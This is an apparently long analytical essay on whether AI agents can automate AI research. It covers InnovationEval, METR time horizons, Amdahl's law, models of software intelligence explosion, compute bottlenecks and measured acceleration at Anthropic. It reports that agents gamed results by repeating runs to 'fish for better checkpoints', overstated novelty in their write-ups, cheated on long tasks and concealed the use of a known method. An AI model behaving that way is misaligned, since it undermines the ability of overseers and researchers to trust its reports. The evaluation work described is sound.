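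This rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw was mainly to blame. A much better harness could still help, and Schema's results on puzzle games show how much a harness built for discovery can add. After some pilot runs, the team asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup, but Fable 5 rewrote many of the rules, often in response to a single incident, and fixed none of the main problems.

### InnovationEval

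Epoch AI's InnovationEval also tests original research, but it uses a numerical score instead of graders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents had to invent a new way of training language models that worked as well as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each agent had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide what to try next.

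The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem and gets a reward. If it writes a program that crashes, the reward may be just 0, even though the computer also produced an error message explaining the crash. SDPO lets the model read that message, then trains it to match the resulting predictions without seeing the message, so it needs no separate teacher.

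GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 125 days, and no internet access. Epoch AI scored them much as RSI Bench does, by the share of a gap they closed, but here the gap runs from a strong existing method to SDPO's result rather than to perfection.

Fable 5's technique made no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that came from outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to.

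Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which lets chance produce a good score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The transcripts show that both models recognized this problem but repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed or useless methods as new.

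Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating of this kind. In their rerun, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, registered its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported that it had found nothing. The most likely reason for the difference is that InnovationEval gave Sol a number it could raise by luck, while the shadow evaluation did not. If so, an AI company can't assume that an agent honest on one research project will be honest on the next, and its staff will have to spend time checking.

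### Models that knew the answer

Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Since these models no longer had to invent the idea, testing them could show whether inventing it was the main obstacle.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up never mentioned the method. Its logs show that it searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but neither it nor the other two models matched the original result.

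A model can have the right idea and still be unable to make it work well. This is compatible with the shadow evaluations, where the engineering went smoothly, because engineering covers several skills. The agents in both studies could write code, fix crashes and keep experiments running. A researcher also has to work out whether the idea or the implementation is at fault when a promising method gives a poor result. Fable 5.1 evidently got that wrong when it abandoned a method that was known to work. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 did little better on NatureBench tasks when it had the original papers.

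InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, SDPO, which was chosen after it had succeeded. Many human researchers must have spent 3,000 GPU-hours on ideas that led nowhere, and few will have published the results. A score of 100% would therefore mean parity with an unusually good project, and an ordinary researcher might score close to zero. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because, they say, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied to Epoch AI's runs, Fable 5's result is weak evidence of what Anthropic's best models can do.

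### Time horizons

A handful of projects can't show how fast AI is improving. The most widely used measure of that is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

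To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If a task takes people t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the estimated chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The constant β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is. With h = 12 and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones.

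In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had been doubling every 196.5 days over the whole period it studied, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The rate since 2023 is equivalent to about sevenfold growth in a year. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is equivalent to about tenfold growth in a year.

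The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on several of the long tasks. Excluding those attempts, METR estimated its horizon at 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (between five and six years of full-time work). METR did not consider this a robust measurement, because too few long tasks remained to test a strong model. The November update added more long tasks.

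The human times are uncertain too. METR's original analysis treats each one as exact, although some come from only a few people and others are estimates because nobody finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. An error as large as the usual difference between people could make horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That makes sense because an error that doubles every model's horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

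### Where feedback is slow or unclear

A time horizon measures performance on the kind of task used to calculate it. Nearly all of METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check, and companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

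The November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Models were weaker on this kind of work than on coding, and they scored the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary also says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but press accounts differ on this point, so the finding that models were weaker on such work is more reliable than the count of zero.

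Designing a test is a realistic sample of AI research. The designer has to think of an ability worth measuring, foresee how a model might score highly without having it, and keep the cost reasonable. No automatic check can confirm that the finished test is good, and the same is true of the choice of experiments for a NeurIPS paper. METR's result therefore fits well with the shadow evaluations, even though a different team obtained it with a different method.

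### Faster models and the shelf life of a failure

Similar failures have disappeared quickly, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these will last. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

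Some of the evidence Kirgis and colleagues cite is also out of date. They note that models didn't get better at the board game Earthborne Rangers with practice, which was true in July but no longer true in October.

Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 all have stronger successors now. In September, METR tested one of the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks (METR, 2026). METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but it was uncertain and had seen less of Anthropic's internal evidence than it did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

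The old tests can't simply be repeated on new models because the personas paper and SDPO are now public, and a better score might come from memory. Each round needs new unpublished work, but then a newer model may do better just because its question was easier. Larger samples would reduce this problem. Epoch AI plans to expand InnovationEval. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they plan to run regular shadow evaluations with more papers and want people who disagree with them to help run the next ones.

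Even if agents consistently fail these tests, that might not hold back AI development much. Companies can use agents to make training cheaper or models faster, and a computer can check whether the agents succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If most of it is raising scores, as Clark's comparison with Lego suggests, agents could speed it up a great deal even if their papers are still rejected.

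## How faster AI research could become a takeoff

If agents can raise scores but can't yet run a good research project alone, companies may automate most of AI research while people do the rest. How much this speeds up research depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. Whether research keeps getting faster depends on whether agents improve at it faster than the problems get harder.

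### When AI does part of the work

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − f for the human part and f/s for the AI part, so it speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

This formula is Amdahl's law, which Clark applied to drug development. If f = 0.8 and s = 10, a 100-day project takes 20 days of human work and 8 days of AI work, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of human work, so the project could never be more than 5 times as fast.

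| Share of work AI does | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI does 80% of the research work at ten times human speed, making it another ten times faster increases the overall speedup by only about a third. Raising its share of the work to 95% at the original speed nearly doubles the overall speedup. Giving AI a new ability can therefore accelerate research more than making it much faster at the work it already does.

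The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. In practice, a team that lacks people to choose between ten ideas might have AI try all ten. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for another. For σ between 0 and 1, the limit becomes

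(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With σ = 0, tasks can't replace each other, and the limit for f = 0.8 is 5, as before. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit rises to about 62. That value comes from a model of the whole economy, because nobody has measured σ well for AI research. Research approaches the limit only if AI labour is almost unlimited.

A company whose research jumps to 3.6 times its old pace and stays there has gained a great deal, but its progress isn't accelerating. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

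### More researchers against harder ideas

Economists have a standard model of this race, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of software, measured by how much AI research a fixed set of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
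- R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, human or AI.
- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.6, they make it only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 71% of its previous value for the same effort.
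- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. It doesn't affect whether progress accelerates.

As long as people do the research, R rises only when companies hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = cA, where c depends on the number of chips, gives

growth rate of A = δ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even though no human limits the pace.

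Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that is 1.07, so each doubling is about 7% quicker than the last. With β = 0.8 it is 0.87, and each doubling takes about 15% longer. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the next ones go like this:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
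| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 10.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 45 months | 121 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must break down before then. Well before that point, the acceleration is fairly mild. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 45 months instead of the 60 they would take at a constant pace. Passing the threshold by a small margin therefore wouldn't cause the sudden explosion people often imagine.

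Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, compared with two months for the first doubling, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

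### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the two cases in the table have r = 1.2 and r = 0.75.

Researchers can estimate r from the period before AI does the research. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli's central estimates are that AI efficiency doubled about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 1.07.

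Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organization Forethought, put r at roughly 1 to 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden later gave a lower central estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for language models and image recognition in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
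|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI in general | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI, based on image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also share data, so they are weaker evidence than six independent studies would be. The chess estimate is below 1 and uses the best data, because Stockfish's developers record the effect of each improvement and the number of tests they run. For image recognition, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate over several years. But a chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model, so better data about chess doesn't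 establish whether the value for language models is above 1.

Software looks unusually favourable for this kind of feedback. Epoch AI cites an estimate that r is only about 0.32 for the whole US economy.

Much of the uncertainty is about how fast AI software has been improving. Tadepalli combines four estimates of the rate. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, is based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only improvements that help at any scale of computing. Used alone, the highest would give r = 1.4 and the lowest r = 0.1. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing everything else in the model.

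The higher estimates also depend on judgment. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate of r, possibly doubling it each time, to account for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which an AI relying on software alone would not have. The increases and the reduction are reasonable, but either could be wrong by enough to move r across the threshold.

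Even if r is below 1, software could improve rapidly for a year. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, though progress would steadily slow. They find this roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in AI's capacity from software and hardware combined. Davidson and Houlden guess that automated research has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

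### Why more copies may not replace a missing ability

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do (f in the first formula). Efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks, so each task gets less. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, and each has its own version of r, which must be above 1.

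Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Capability improved fast enough for an explosion in 85% of them, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. If that is right, the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to stop an explosion than a lack of ability is.

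But the favourable result for capability relies on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI with a given horizon can do every research task up to that length, and that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length, though. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to see that an experiment can't answer the question, while the agents in the shadow evaluations spent days without seeing it. METR also found that models were weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. If AI can't do some essential tasks however long its horizon becomes, the share of work that needs people stops shrinking and Tadepalli's capability condition eventually fails.

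In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain also roughly doubles research effort, which is about 15% more research productivity per point.

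Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point, assuming that a 16-point rise in the index made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported. At 15% per point, the same rise would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain was probably below 9%. But the estimate is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the gain from the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average is.

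Progress might also accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which making a model requires two processes, each accounting for half the computing cost, and AI is good at improving only one. Making that process a hundred times cheaper would cut the total cost by only 49.5%. They expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help most where a computer can check an improvement cheaply. That fits the recent benchmarks, on which agents reduced costs more reliably than they improved quality.

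### The compute objection

AI researchers need chips to think with, but they also need chips for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and its old supply of chips might find most of them waiting for results. Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, this time between compute and labour, is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). Y, K and L are each scaled so that today's value is 1.

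Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5, the pace of progress changes as follows:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |

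The value −0.4 comes from a study of labour and machinery in US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economic estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research were like manufacturing, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast.

Progress would then slow again. Near the ceiling, better software barely speeds up research, while ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

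The borderline case, σ = 1, has no ceiling, but extra labour brings smaller returns. Ho and Whitfill suppose that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for a third. Doubling labour alone then does a third as much as doubling both, so the effective value of r falls about threefold, to below 1. With the same compute share (α = 2/3), the ceiling for ρ = −0.4 would also fall, to about 2.8. Compute's share of research therefore matters about as much as how replaceable compute is.

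### Estimating how replaceable compute is

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee.

They did, and the estimate was σ = 2.58, which would mean no compute ceiling. But the largest models were also growing, so each test at close to full size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-full-size experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

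The two results support opposite conclusions, and it is hard to tell which is right from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates would still hold if the true ratio were constant at some other level, but both could be badly wrong if it changed as companies grew. The second is especially at risk, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-full-size experiments never changes.

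Forethought argues that compute is less of an obstacle than the economic estimates imply. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. A smarter researcher can plan a better experiment, find a bug before it spoils a run, or stop a run once the answer is clear.

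More efficient software also lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, the same chips can train two. One objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and those models keep growing. Forethought replies that the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell sharply over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

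That is a good argument against the extreme estimate of σ near zero, but it isn't decisive, since companies were also hiring quickly and spending more on research. Forethought allows for a ceiling, with ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. The exact value within that range matters little at first, since the table shows that ten times the labour raises the pace to between 2.8 and 3.2 times today's. It becomes important only after labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought puts the chance of a very large explosion despite compute limits at 10% to 40%. It defines such an explosion as effective training compute (which counts better software as extra computing power) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

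Another difficulty is that some of the best ideas help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. An AI company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore run out of useful ideas much sooner than past progress suggests. However, researchers may have found large-scale improvements mainly because they expected to have more compute and looked for ways to use it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the compute argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky.

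Training takes time as well as chips. If every new generation of AI needs a two-month training run, there can be at most six generations a year, however fast the researchers think. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. But an efficiency gain used to shorten runs can't also make the next model better, so software research would need higher returns for progress to keep accelerating.

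Experiments could replace some of this speculation. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies could do this more cheaply with teams of AI agents.

Companies are also unlikely to stop buying chips. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power, which makes AI better still. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, this wider feedback loop can sustain an acceleration even when better software alone can't. This acceleration would probably be slower, since companies have to build data centres and find power for them.

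### Where discovering hidden rules comes in

Working out the rules of a DiG-bench game resembles finding out from a few experiments why a model behaves as it does, which is one part of AI research. In the model of partial automation, gaining this ability raises f, and how much that raises the limit on speedup depends on how much of the work AI already does. Suppose this part makes up 10% of AI research and tasks can't replace each other. Adding the ability then raises the greatest possible speedup from 2x to 2.5x if AI already does 50% of the work, and from about 7x to 20x if it already does 85%.

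Clark's forecast assumes something like the second situation, but the shadow evaluations suggest that AI still lacks more than one ability. A model could match people on DiG-bench and still depend on them for the other abilities.

Being better at discovery could also ease the shortage of compute. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two effectively has twice as many chips for experiments, which doubles the maximum pace of progress. ARC-AGI-3 measures this efficiency better than DiG-bench does, because it penalizes extra actions. But an experiment in either benchmark takes only a keypress, while an experiment in AI research can occupy hundreds of chips for days.

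AI could accelerate research without matching a skilled human researcher. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Where software can check the results using little compute, hundreds of thousands of mediocre AI researchers might achieve more than a few experts.

Parity is also not *sufficient*, partly because an AI that reaches it may be expensive to run. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. GPT-6 Astra also cost far more per game than human testers when it matched their baseline on ARC-AGI-3. At such prices, a company would gain little research effort by replacing its staff. Even cheaper copies would be idle most of the time if research were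 limited by experiments, training time or human judgment.

If Tadepalli is right that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, the cost of achieving a score on a discovery benchmark may be more informative than the score itself. Battleday and colleagues could record each year the cost of running the cheapest model that matches Claude Opus 5's 50 wins on DiG-bench. Unlike a model's first perfect score, a rapid fall in that cost would show that AI labour for this kind of work was becoming plentiful.

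## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

A company that uses AI in its own research can look for signs of a takeoff without a discovery benchmark by checking whether its models are improving faster than before. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR check this using internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

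### Anthropic's own figures

Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, had already published some of Anthropic's internal figures in *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the last figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its value.

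In a test that Anthropic runs on every new model, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

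Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speedup, because the figure depends on how much the starting program could be improved. Engineers have usually already removed the obvious waste from a company's real training code. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all started from the same program.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whose next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time. At those rates, about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be detours for Mythos Preview to win half of all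 comparisons.

In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated their output with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median estimate was four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold figure to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It describes a benefit that large as very unlikely.

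There is good reason to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) criticized an earlier one, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried instead to estimate productivity from the amount of code, and concluded that eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

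Neither OpenAI's internal RSI index nor the staff time that GPT-5.6 Sol may have saved on the Luna project shows how fast the company's models are improving overall.

### Why a 52-fold speedup shrinks

If a researcher spends 10% of their time optimizing code, Amdahl's law implies that doing it 52 times as fast makes the whole job only about 11% faster.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering makes AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. Algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

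Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to ask how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes from using more computing power for training and from using it more efficiently, and the two growth rates add together. If better software normally supplies a share s of the growth, and the rest continues at its old pace, software must improve faster by a factor of

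m = 1 + 1/s

Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress m times as fast therefore takes m² times as much labour.

| Software's usual share of progress | Software speedup needed to double the overall pace | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
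| 60% | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 5.1 |

Cotra's range for the labour speedup is 4 to 9 times, which allows for uncertainty about the overall pace and AI's part in it. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. A tenfold speedup means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

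Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, and Cotra finds the agreement with the calculation surprisingly good. This is weak confirmation because the staff's figure is the same kind of self-report that METR criticized. The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. If it grew faster, a smaller gain in labour would be enough.

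### METR's estimate

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

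The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
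| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making about 23 months' worth of progress in a year. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

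Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos in an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models don't fit that pattern. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report on one of its Haiku models. The result surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

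METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a computer or language model can grade. Progress on messier work, where METR has found models weaker, could be slower. AECI is also built from benchmarks, and models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. The evidence therefore still depends on test scores, although it doesn't require models to match people.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

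METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, the simplest reading is that it would be about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. A change in how people train models can evidently nearly double the pace of progress. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after that change. The new acceleration is therefore in addition to the earlier one and needs a separate explanation.

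Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than 50% of that acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company also had a strong incentive to give them more chips.

Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

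(labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If labour becomes four times as productive and compute stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. If compute also grows fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast, and much of the gain comes from the extra chips. This is a serious objection, but it depends on Anthropic having expanded its experiment compute in proportion. Internal figures for that compute would largely settle the matter and show how much of the acceleration could continue on a fixed supply of chips, as an explosion driven by software alone would require.

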